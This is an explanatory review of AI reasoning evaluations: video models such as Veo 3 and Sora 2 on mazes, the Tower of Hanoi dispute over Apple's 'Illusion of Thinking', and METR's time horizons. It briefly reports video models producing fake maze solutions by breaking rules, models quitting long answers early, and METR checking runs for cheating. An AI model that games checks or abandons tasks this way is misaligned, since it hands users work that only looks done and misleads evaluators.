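A success rate above zero may be no better than guessing. One of the measured tasks was to line up the animals in a picture, between one and nine of them, so that a program could check the number. A system that picked a number from one to nine at random would be right at least once in twelve attempts about 76% of the time, and under the rule it would then qualify as able to count.

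### The seven measured tasks

The measured tasks are better evidence, because they use many images and most have automatic scoring. The team generated 50 random mazes at each grid size. A program followed a red circle through every frame and rejected the video if the circle crossed a wall or the goal moved. On 5×5 grids, Veo 3 found a legal route in at least one of ten attempts for 78% of the mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2. With 50 mazes, the margin of error on the 78% is about ±11 points, so the improvement over Veo 2 is far too large to be chance.

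But 78% is a pass@10 score, and someone who asks for one video will see a lower rate. If all the mazes were equally hard, the success rate p of a single attempt would satisfy

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.78

which gives p ≈ 14%. The mazes were surely not equally hard, and this makes 14% the lowest average rate that fits the result. When some mazes are easy for the model, most of the ten attempts at them are superfluous, so it takes more successes overall to reach 78%. In the extreme case, the model would solve 78% of the mazes every time and the others never, and its single-attempt rate would also be 78%.

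Wiedemer and colleagues plot the single-attempt results for these mazes on a graph. The only single-attempt maze rate they give as a number is from the broad part of the study, where Veo 3 got the mouse to the cheese in 2 of 12 videos, or 17%. This is close to 14%, but all 12 videos used the same drawing, and 2 successes in 12 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 48%.

Other scores also describe the best of many results. In the animal task, Veo 3 reached up to 93% with ten attempts, but random guessing would reach 69%, based on the paper's formula for chance. For outlining objects in a photograph, Veo 3 scored 0.74 out of 1 for overlap with the correct outlines. That score comes from the best frame in the best of ten videos, which contain 1,920 frames in total. Wiedemer and colleagues say that nobody knows the best frame in advance, so they also report the score for the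 last frame where they can.

Veo 3 scored 0.77 on edge detection with ten attempts, while a specialised model scored 0.90. The gap may overstate Veo 3's weakness, because some of its drawings included foliage and tyre profiles that the human annotators had left out of the reference.

The visual analogies are the most informative failure in the paper. Each problem showed one object changing, for instance by growing or turning, and Veo 3 had to apply the same change to another object. It handled changes of colour and size, but on reflections and rotations it scored below the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers. When the team took the most common answer from up to ten attempts, accuracy on these two changes fell as they added attempts. Random errors would tend to cancel out in such a vote, but Veo 3 repeatedly reflected or rotated the object along the wrong axis. A pass@10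 score would have hidden this, because adding attempts can never lower it.

The wording of the prompt made a very large difference to the model's success. In one task the model had to complete a coloured pattern so that its right half mirrored its left. Across ten prompts, success ranged from 8% to 48% on recognisable shapes and from 4% to 68% on random patterns. The best prompt asked for an instant reflection along the central vertical axis and told the model to leave the existing pattern alone. The worst prompt for shapes asked for a time-lapse of a professional artist drawing a symmetrical pattern. There were only 25 images of each kind, so small differences between prompts could be due to chance, but gaps of 40 and 64 points are well beyond it.

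### The prompt rewriter

The team reached Veo 3 through a Google service in which a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the video model receives it. A language model that can solve a puzzle might therefore put the answer into the new prompt, so the video model would only have to draw it. Wiedemer and colleagues think this probably happened with the Sudoku, a 4×4 puzzle that Veo 3 completed in 8 of 12 videos. They treat the rewriter and the video model as one system, which is reasonable for judging the product, but their title makes a claim about video models.

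As a check, the researchers gave the input images to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model. It could not reliably solve three key tasks, which were the mazes, the symmetry patterns and a picture of a robot that has to drive to a blue area, so the rewriter probably didn't supply complete solutions to those three. The check doesn't cover the other reasoning tasks, and a language model that solves a puzzle only occasionally could still account for some of the results when one success in twelve is enough. Running the same prompts with and without the rewriter would have been a more direct test.

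### Performance as a lower bound

Wiedemer and colleagues argue that their results underestimate Veo 3 because the same task can be presented in many ways, and nobody has tried them all. A maze can appear as a black-and-white grid, a video game or the floor plan of a flat, and the answer can be shown as a line, a moving object or a glowing path. Citing Firestone's distinction between performance and competence, they conclude that a measured score is a lower bound on what the model can do, even for the tasks they list as failures. Their symmetry results support the argument. On random patterns, Veo 3 succeeded 4% of the time with the worst prompt and 68% with a better one, so a tester who had tried only the worst prompt would have missed the ability.

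Combined with the "above zero" rule, however, this argument means that no result of the kind the team collected for its 62 tasks could count against the claim that Veo 3 has a given ability. One success in twelve attempts is enough to show the ability, and if all twelve fail, the conclusion is only that nobody has found the right prompt.

Evidence that the successes have a different source, such as the rewriter, lucky guesses or a broken rule, could count against the claim. So could a long and varied search for a working prompt that found none. The claim could also be made more specific. For example, a test on fifty new mazes could refute the claim that "Veo 3 solves at least half of new 5×5 mazes on the first attempt."

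The team also expects better results from methods that use more computing on each task, because pass@10 was "consistently higher than pass@1 with no signs of a plateau". The higher pass@10 is almost no evidence for this, since the best of ten attempts cannot be worse than the first. But the lack of a plateau is evidence that more attempts would help, provided there is a way to pick out the good ones.

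### Twelve kinds of reasoning, six videos each

A month later, a second broad study of Veo 3 was much less favorable. In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the model on MME-CoF, their collection of 59 cases chosen by experts. The cases cover 12 kinds of reasoning, including geometry, physics, counting, charts and medical images. Veo 3 made six videos for each case, and the researchers rated its performance good, moderate or bad.

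Guo and colleagues found that Veo 3 did well on short, simple problems. It could zoom in on a conspicuous handbag, rotate a flat scene by a small angle or follow a path with few branches, though it did not follow the path consistently across attempts. It almost always failed on long routes with many branches, and when it had to rotate flat scenes further, it often changed their three-dimensional structure. In one manipulation task, a new cucumber appeared in the video in place of the one the model should have moved. They conclude that video models are "not yet reliable as standalone zero-shot reasoners".

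This contradicts the DeepMind paper less than it seems. Both studies found occasional successes on small problems and many failures, but the DeepMind paper tested whether Veo 3 ever succeeds, while MME-CoF tested whether a user could depend on it. MME-CoF also relies on demonstrations, with about five cases for each kind of reasoning. Six failures in a row are consistent with a success rate as high as 39%, so a "bad" rating doesn't show that Veo 3 would never solve the case.

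To compare models, Guo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score the videos from 0 to 4 on five criteria. Veo 3 averaged 1.45, and OpenAI's Sora 2 had the highest average at 1.72. These averages are hard to interpret as measures of reasoning because three of the criteria reward smooth, stable or well-framed video. Kling, an older model, scored 2.43 for visual stability but 0.01 for following the instructions, and even Sora 2 scored only 0.59 for following them.

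### Mazes solved by breaking the rules

Mazes are a better probe than a mixed collection of cases because a program can check a route and a tester can adjust the difficulty. They also show how much a model's score depends on what the tester counts as a solution.

*Reasoning via Video* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VR-Bench, a set of 7,920 maze videos. It covers regular, curved and three-dimensional mazes, fields of traps, and Sokoban, a box-pushing game. Its "success rate" counts any video in which the moving object ends up in the goal area, even if it went through a wall. Its "exact match" requires the object to follow the shortest route without deviating. On regular mazes, Sora 2 reached the goal in 75.0% of cases and matched the shortest route in 1.4%.

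Wan and colleagues saw videos in which balls broke through walls or vanished and reappeared elsewhere, and in which the layout of a maze changed from frame to frame. So they had a language model check each video for five kinds of violation, such as jumps in the movement. Veo 3.1 Pro, a successor to Veo 3, passed an average of 2.5 of the five checks on regular mazes and 1.5 on trap fields.

*MMGR* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard between these two extremes. It accepts any route, but a video gets credit only if the path reaches the target, crosses no wall and leaves the maze unaltered. Veo 3 scored 3.67% on 240 mazes with five videos for each, which corresponds to 44 successes in 1,200 videos, and Sora 2 scored zero.

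| Model | Test | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | Wiedemer and colleagues, 5×5 mazes | A legal route in at least one of ten videos | 78% |
| Veo 3 | Cai and colleagues, three difficulty levels | A legal route and an unaltered maze, per video | 3.67% |
| Veo 3.1 Pro | Wan and colleagues, regular mazes | Ending at the goal | 47.2% |
| Veo 3.1 Pro | Wan and colleagues, regular mazes | Exactly the shortest route | 0% |
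| Sora 2 | Wan and colleagues, regular mazes | Ending at the goal | 75.0% |
| Sora 2 | Wan and colleagues, regular mazes | Exactly the shortest route | 1.4% |
| Sora 2 | Cai and colleagues, three difficulty levels | A legal route and an unaltered maze, per video | 0% |

Much of the apparent conflict over Veo 3 comes from differences in the number of attempts. Ten attempts at 3.67% each would give a pass@10 of about 31% on equally hard mazes, and a 78% success rate with ten attempts may mean a rate as low as 14% with one. Even 14% is almost four times 3.67%, and different maze sizes and prompts may both have contributed to that gap. Cai and colleagues used standard prompts without tuning them for each model, whereas the DeepMind team chose its prompts carefully.

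The scoring program may also have missed some solutions. It agreed with human judges on 95.56% of the Veo 3 maze videos that both checked, but so few videos succeed that a program that rejected every one would agree about as often. If every disagreement was a solution that the program missed, the true success rate would be around 8%.

The Sudoku results are harder to reconcile. Veo 3 solved one 4×4 puzzle in two-thirds of its attempts in the DeepMind team's tests, but it solved none of the 300 puzzles in MMGR, which included other 4×4 grids. Cai and colleagues also required the printed clues to stay unchanged, and they report that Veo 3 often altered them. A favourable puzzle or a helpful rewritten prompt could explain the earlier success, but neither study shows which.

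Sora 2's scores on the two benchmarks are more consistent than they appear. Its true rate of legal solutions in VR-Bench must be between the 1.4% that took the shortest route and the 75.0% that ended at the goal, and the zero in MMGR suggests that it is near the bottom of this range. This also casts doubt on Wan and colleagues' conclusion that video models cope with harder mazes better than language models do. They report that Sora 2 even reached the goal more often in harder curved mazes, but their measure ignores walls, so it cannot show whether Sora 2 planned better or took more shortcuts through them.

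The newest closed models in these comparisons, Sora 2, Veo 3.1 and Hailuo 2.3, all date from 2025. Hailuo 2.3 reached the goal in 68.1% of regular mazes but never by the shortest route. VR-Bench did not include the original Veo 3, so it cannot show whether Veo 3.1 was an improvement. Google announced Veo 2 and Veo 3 about half a year apart, and the score on 5×5 mazes rose from 14% to 78% between them, so these results may be a poor guide to video models released since.

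### When the model commits to a route

*Video Models Reason Early* (Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky, 2026), a study from Princeton University, examined the process by which two open video models, Wan2.2 and HunyuanVideo-1.5, solve mazes. Most of the mazes came from Frozen Lake, a game in which an elf must cross a grid to reach a gift without stepping into a lake.

Both models work by diffusion. They start from random noise and remove it in steps until a video remains, which takes Wan2.2 40 steps. During training, a model learns from mixtures of a real video x₀ and noise ε,

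x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

where t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the clean video). The model learns to predict v = ε − x₀, the direction from the video to the noise. At any step, x_t − tv is therefore its current estimate of the finished video, and the researchers can decode this estimate and see which route the elf is taking.

Newman and colleagues compared where movement occurred in the grid in the early estimates and in the finished video. On 4×4 mazes, the two were already 93% similar after five of the 40 steps. The remaining steps mostly improved the picture. When they added fresh noise to a half-finished video and let the model continue, the route changed little, whereas a new seed usually produced a quite different one.

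This bears on the rewriter problem, at least for these two models. The route varies with the seed while the maze and the instructions stay the same, so it cannot simply come from the text. It also challenges the idea of chain-of-frames reasoning. Each early estimate covers the whole video, from the elf's first move to its last. If the route is already fixed in the first few estimates, the model is not working it out frame by frame as the elf walks, and the comparison with a language model's written steps is misleading. Whether Veo 3 works the same way is unknown, because outsiders cannot inspect it.

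Newman and colleagues used the early estimates to allocate computation more efficiently. The computation needed to generate ten complete Wan2.2 videos is also enough to run five steps on each of 73 candidates and finish the best one. A program ranks the candidates using the positions of the elf, the gift and the lakes. With this amount of computation, Wan2.2's success rate on 6×6 mazes rose from 43.6% to 55.1%, counting two finished videos per maze.

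### Which mazes defeat the models

The same researchers then found that a maze's difficulty for Wan2.2 depended mainly on the length of the route and hardly at all on the number of lakes. On 8×8 grids, the model solved 62.2% of the mazes with a randomly placed gift but only 7.5% of those with the gift in the far corner. It was reliable on routes of up to nine steps, even on large grids, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on routes of 13 steps or more.

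Wan2.2's ability to solve mazes has a difficulty threshold, so it would have looked competent if tested only on small mazes and incapable of planning if tested only on large ones with distant goals.

Beyond the threshold, the videos often showed a false solution. In one, the gift jumped from the far corner to a cell beside the elf. In another, a second elf appeared near the gift and collected it while the first stood still. Cai and colleagues found that Veo 3 similarly invented a second traveller in a navigation task. Newman and colleagues describe this as cheating, but the word implies more intent than the evidence supports. The models learned to produce videos that match a description, and a video in which an elf reaches a gift matches the prompt quite well. The models also had trouble with simple mazes in which the elf had to go around a lake to reach the gift, so long routes were not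 their only difficulty.

The researchers suspected that the videos were too short for the long routes. They used the last frame of a promising attempt as the first frame of a new video, so that a route could span up to three videos. On routes of 10 to 13 steps, choosing among complete videos had solved 7% of the mazes. Ranking early estimates raised this to 16%, and chaining videos raised it to 67%. The threshold near 12 steps was therefore largely due to how much fits into one video.

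Part of that improvement came from outside the video model. Chaining used up to three times the computing, and a program with full knowledge of the maze decided which attempt to continue and from where. Chaining is also limited because errors accumulate from one video to the next. Wan2.2 solved only 15% of mazes with routes of 14 or more steps. A faster version of HunyuanVideo-1.5, which generates video in eight steps instead of 40, gained much less from chaining. Even on the smallest grids, most of its failures came from breaking the rules, which longer videos would not prevent.

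Training can also raise a model's limit. Wan and colleagues trained a smaller version of Wan2.2 on solved mazes, and the share of regular mazes in which it reached the goal rose from 6.9% to 76.4%. In a separate test, they trained it only on easy trap fields, and its success rate on hard ones rose from zero to 62.5%. The model's failures before this training were a poor guide to what it could learn to do.

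The trained model still failed on some kinds of input, which its average score did not show. It reached the goal in every trap field drawn in the style of its training examples. When the researchers changed only the drawing style, its success rate fell to 38.9% in one new style and 1.4% in another, although the same kind of change made almost no difference in three-dimensional mazes.

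## The Tower of Hanoi dispute: when a deep probe finds the wrong limit

Wan2.2 failed on long mazes largely because its videos were too short. A dispute about the cause of a similar failure began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from a team at Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The team tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long intermediate "thinking" before they answer, and reported that the models' accuracy drops to near zero once a puzzle passes a certain size. The researchers suggested that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

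### Four puzzles with a size setting

Shojaee and colleagues wanted a test that they could make harder without changing its rules. They also wanted to avoid published mathematics questions, which a model may have seen in training. They chose four puzzles:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves at size N |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of N disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
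| Checker Jumping | Make N red and N blue checkers swap sides on a line with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Row N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs and a two-person boat |
| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into given stacks | Roughly proportional to N |

The team tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For comparison, they also ran Claude with thinking turned off and DeepSeek-V3, R1's non-thinking counterpart. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, without tools, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator then played out each list of moves, and one illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

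On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the thinking models or better. The thinking models did better on medium puzzles, and all the models failed on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the thinking models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts (probably 4 of 22, since the team discarded answers in the wrong format), and its accuracy collapsed at nine. The models thought more as the puzzles got larger, but near the point of collapse they began to think less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

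A staircase procedure would have put more attempts near the threshold, but 25 attempts at each puzzle size are enough to show accuracy falling from nearly 100% to zero. The critics mostly accepted the accuracy curves and argued about their cause.

### Puzzles that had no solution

The first version of the paper included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that these puzzles have no solution, because a boat that size works for at most five pairs. A model that recognised the puzzle as impossible would have received the same zero as one that made a mistake.

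Lawsen credits Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, with most of the writing in his reply. The Decoder reports that he meant it as a joke, that it contained many mistakes and that people took it for a serious rebuttal. But he was right about the boat, and the result he relied on comes from published mathematics.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs from their revised paper. They also replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle has a solution. This is a good defence of the threshold they reported, because the impossible puzzles had only added uninformative zeros beyond it.

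*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) then repeated the test with only solvable puzzles, giving Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each. Gemini had little trouble with the two-person boat, where the models Apple tested had failed with three pairs. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but struggled with five pairs and a three-person boat.

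The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because a four-seat boat allows a simple routine. Two pairs row over, one pair rows back to fetch the next, and this repeats until everyone is across after 197 crossings. No actor ever leaves their own agent. A three-seat boat doesn't allow this routine. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, since adding pairs does not make the puzzle steadily harder.

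The number of moves isn't a reliable measure of difficulty either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, yet failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that a puzzle's difficulty for such models also depends on how many moves are possible at each step and how local their effects are. Lawsen notes that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which can be very hard to find, while the simulator accepted any valid one.

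### Answers that were too long

Lawsen also argued that some Tower of Hanoi answers could not fit within the token limit. He estimates 10 tokens per move, so a full answer takes about

10 × (2^N − 1) tokens

At ten tokens a move, the full answer takes 2,550 tokens for eight disks, 40,950 for twelve and 81,910 for thirteen. With a limit of 64,000, no model could have written out the answer for thirteen disks or more, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes from the revised paper. But the models' accuracy collapsed at sizes where the answer was far shorter than the limit, as Lawsen concedes. The first version of his critique assumed that models list all the moves so far after every move, which would take over 300,000 tokens for eight disks. Readers told him that models don't do this, and he corrected it.

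A model may still stop early when it has room to continue. Lawsen cites a model that broke off its list of moves "to avoid making this too long". Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured how often this happens. They gave six models 30 problems at each size, up to 12 disks, and had a panel of language models look for statements that the task was too long or too complex to complete. Such statements appeared in 73% of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% for DeepSeek-R1, both of which were in Apple's study. The share was lower for the other four models, at 42% for Kimi K2 Thinking, 20% for o4-mini, 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

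This probably explains much of the drop in thinking that Shojaee and colleagues observed on large puzzles, but it doesn't show that the models would have succeeded if they had continued. Igbinedion and colleagues found that further training on successful solutions without such statements reduced the behaviour by more than half and raised accuracy more than training on all successful solutions did. Some of those solutions came from stronger models, so the training may have taught a better method as well as the habit of finishing.

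Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the need for a long answer by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) likewise judged that its 30,000-token limit was not the main obstacle for the models it tested. Answer length therefore can't account for all the failures, though Gemini still had to get every move right even when it answered in short portions.

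### Writing a program instead

Lawsen tried another way to avoid the long list of moves. He asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens per answer, but gives no exact rate and says he could not afford many trials.

Shojaee and colleagues answer that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data, so a model can reproduce one without working anything out. They compare their test to a mathematics exam where the teacher wants to see students integrate by hand. This is a fair reason to exclude programs from a test of step-by-step reasoning, but programs still matter when judging what a model can do for users, who would normally be glad to have them.

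The two tests measure different abilities. A correct program shows that a model can state a procedure, and a correct list of 255 moves shows that it can also carry out the procedure move by move without an error. A model that passes the first test and fails the second lacks reliable execution, which is a weakness, but it may still have a correct method for solving the puzzle.

### How small errors add up

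To move N disks, a player moves the N − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then the largest, and then the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^N − 1 in total. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is

p^(2^N − 1)

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of getting them all right. A model that is right on 99.9% of moves would solve eight disks 77% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks 2% of the time. A graph of these results would show a collapse even though the model's accuracy on each move stayed the same.

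DeepSeek-R1's results fit this pattern. Squaring its 18.2% success rate at eight disks gives about 3% at nine, or less than one expected success in 25 attempts, so the collapse from eight disks to nine needs no special explanation. With so few attempts, though, the true rate at eight could be anywhere from about 5% to 40%.

*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) gives another example, from Mamba-type models trained on towers of up to eight disks. On 12 disks, these models got at least 99.75% of tokens right, but how often they produced a complete solution varied between training runs. If a model got each token right with a probability of exactly 99.75%, independently of the others, and needed only one token per move, it would get all 4,095 moves right about once in 28,000 attempts.

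Shojaee and colleagues offer several arguments against this kind of explanation. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token, and it still collapsed at eight disks. This rules out random token choice as the main cause. But the most probable token can also be wrong, so errors can still add up.

They also found that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks. This is strong evidence that the token limit wasn't the cause. It also rules out an error rate as low as 0.1% per move, because the first error in failed ten-disk attempts would then come at around move 430 on average. An error rate of about 1%, however, would put the average first error near move 100.

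The same rate would explain a finding they call inconsistent. Models sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. At a constant error rate of 1% per move, about 39% of attempts would fail within the first 50 moves and 37% would get past move 100, however many disks there were.

A constant error rate cannot be the whole story, though. At 1% per move, Claude would have solved five disks only 73% of the time, and it was nearly perfect. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the formula for independent errors fits poorly. They propose that small errors build up in the attention mechanism, the part of a model that picks out relevant earlier tokens, until the total crosses a threshold and the model produces a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q that represents how many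 plausible wrong answers compete with the right one. When q is 2, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this with a constant error rate of 0.1%, with r chosen so that both formulas give 50% at the same length:

| Disks | Moves | Constant error rate | Errors that build up (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 99% |
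| 9 | 511 | 60% | 72% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 27% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% | 8% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 2% |

If errors build up, accuracy stays near 100% for longer and then falls more steeply. This looks even more like a sudden loss of ability, but it can happen without any failure of planning.

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks, including a version of the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. They numbered the disks at random, so that a memorised solution would be useless, told the model which disk to move at each step, and asked for the first c moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, even though the model had almost nothing to plan. This failure supports their explanation more strongly than the formula's fit to the data, which alone would be weak evidence because other formulas can produce similar curves.

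### Telling a slip from a bad plan

Shojaee and colleagues had found something similar. When they put the full Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. If the models had failed because they could not find a plan, the algorithm should have helped. The team concluded that the models are also bad at carrying out steps, which is close to what Raju and Netrapalli believe. Much of the remaining disagreement is over whether carrying out a long procedure without error counts as reasoning.

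"The Illusion of Thinking" also gave models an algorithm for Checker Jumping and again found no real improvement. That result is harder to interpret, because the algorithm tells the model to try moves and backtrack from dead ends, so the model still has to search for the solution.

The kind of error also helps show why a model failed. Apple's simulator recorded the first Hanoi move that broke a rule, such as taking a disk from under another one. An illegal move suggests that the model has lost track of where the disks are. A model that tracked the disks correctly but planned badly would make legal moves that lead nowhere. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw this when they had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns. The pair began to struggle at only four disks, and in most trials it made no illegal moves but went back and forth endlessly, which looks much more like a failure of planning.

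River Crossing gives the best support for Apple's original claim. A model would have to get about 6% of its moves wrong for small errors alone to cut its success on an 11-move puzzle to 50%. At that rate, Claude would have solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, only about 14% of the time. Claude also tended to make its first River Crossing mistake by about the fourth crossing. It evidently had trouble with the constraints themselves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few examples of the puzzle with more than two pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success with the two-person boat shows that not all reasoning models of the time shared the weakness.

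### One move at a time

A more direct way to separate the causes is to test the model repeatedly on just the step where it failed. If it usually gets the step right, the original error was a slip, but if it keeps making the same mistake, the step itself is difficult for it.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, did this with the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. They gave the model the best strategy and asked for one move per request, showing it only the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step. In Checker Jumping, the error rate was near zero on most steps but exceeded 50% on a few for o4-mini with 12 or more checkers of each colour and for GPT-5.2 with 15.

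As with Veo 3's visual analogies, a majority vote helps only against errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If a model makes independent errors 8% of the time and the software takes the majority of eleven answers, the majority will be wrong less than once in 10,000 steps. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 75% of the time, which is worse than a single answer.

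*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used this kind of voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The prompt stated a simple rule for choosing the next move, and each request covered only one step. The result is therefore evidence of what a model can do when given the method and a suitable harness, but it is little evidence of whether the model could plan the solution itself.

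In Checker Jumping, voting could not overcome the hard steps. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in every run with 14 checkers of each colour and in 96% of runs with 16, but never with 15. A tester who raised the size one step at a time and stopped at the first collapse would have reported a difficulty threshold at 15 and missed the larger puzzles that the model could solve. The hard steps also differed from model to model, so they are probably not inherent in the puzzle.

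Pushkin and Abbé got past most of these steps by having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, and voting on the results. GPT-5.2 then solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers of each colour and 80% of those with 17. They ran it at low reasoning effort, so even these results may understate what it can do.

These results, the best on Apple's puzzles in the 2026 studies, depend on a supplied strategy and on software that divides up the work. When Igbinedion and colleagues asked for the whole solution in a single answer, the models still generally struggled as the number of disks grew. The models in both studies all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

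By raising the puzzle size step by step, Shojaee and colleagues obtained a curve and a threshold for each model, and later work has broadly confirmed both for the Tower of Hanoi. Varying size alone could not show why the models failed, because a larger puzzle needs a longer answer, offers more chances to slip, and may also be harder to plan. The right way to improve a model depends on the cause. More tokens would help only if the answer doesn't fit within the limit. Training can discourage a model from stopping early, and voting corrects occasional slips, but a step that the model consistently gets wrong needs a different method or a better model.

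## METR's time horizons: a broad task suite that ran out of hard tasks

Apple's puzzles had a size setting that served as an imperfect measure of difficulty. Most useful work has no such setting, and there is no obvious way to compare the difficulty of fixing a web server with that of training a classifier. METR uses the time that skilled people need for each task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the resulting measure, the time horizon at a 50% success rate.

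A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since many copies of a model could solve them at the same time.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its estimates, describes a set of tasks that a program can score, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. Where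 METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks.

METR then chooses a harness for the model, using a small set of development tasks to find and fix spurious failures. After that it runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set, and reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated. The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the results:

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

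P is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as t increases. This is the item response curve from earlier, with log t as the difficulty and log h as the ability.

Suppose a suite has ten tasks at each of three lengths, and a model attempts each task six times:

| Human time | Successes in 60 runs | Success rate |
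|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 48 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 30 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 12 | 20% |

A curve with h = 2 hours and k = 1 fits these results exactly. Each time the task gets four times longer, the ratio of successes to failures falls by a factor of four, from 4:1 to 1:1 to 1:4. The model's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Real results scatter widely around the curve, and METR calculates a 95% interval for the estimate by repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs.

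### Too few tasks that the model fails

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. On the old suite, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. On the new one it was 2.3 times, so the extra long tasks clearly helped. Newer models soon used up that improvement:

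| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 12.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 6.5 |

The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower than that for Opus 4.6, but it deserves little trust. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and when METR added the model in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

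Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't to bracket the model's ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little to set an upper limit on the estimate. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

More short tasks would not have fixed this, because a trial gives the most information about a model's time horizon when the model's chance of success is near 50%. For example, two models with horizons of 16 and 32 hours on a curve with k = 1 would succeed on 15-minute tasks 98.5% and 99.2% of the time, and an evaluator would need about 3,000 independent runs of each model to tell them apart reliably. On 16-hour tasks, they would succeed 50% and 67% of the time, and the evaluator would need only about 130 runs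 of each.

Small faults in the tasks would also distort the comparison. If 1% of the 15-minute tasks were broken and impossible to pass, the 32-hour model's success rate would drop to 98.2%. On the same curve, that rate would imply a horizon of about 14 hours, which is less than the weaker model's true horizon.

Running the few long tasks more often would help only a little, because a model tends to pass or fail the same task consistently. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a model either always passes or always fails each of the five longest tasks, thirty runs provide no more information than one run of each task, and the margin of error on a 50% success rate is still around ±44 percentage points.

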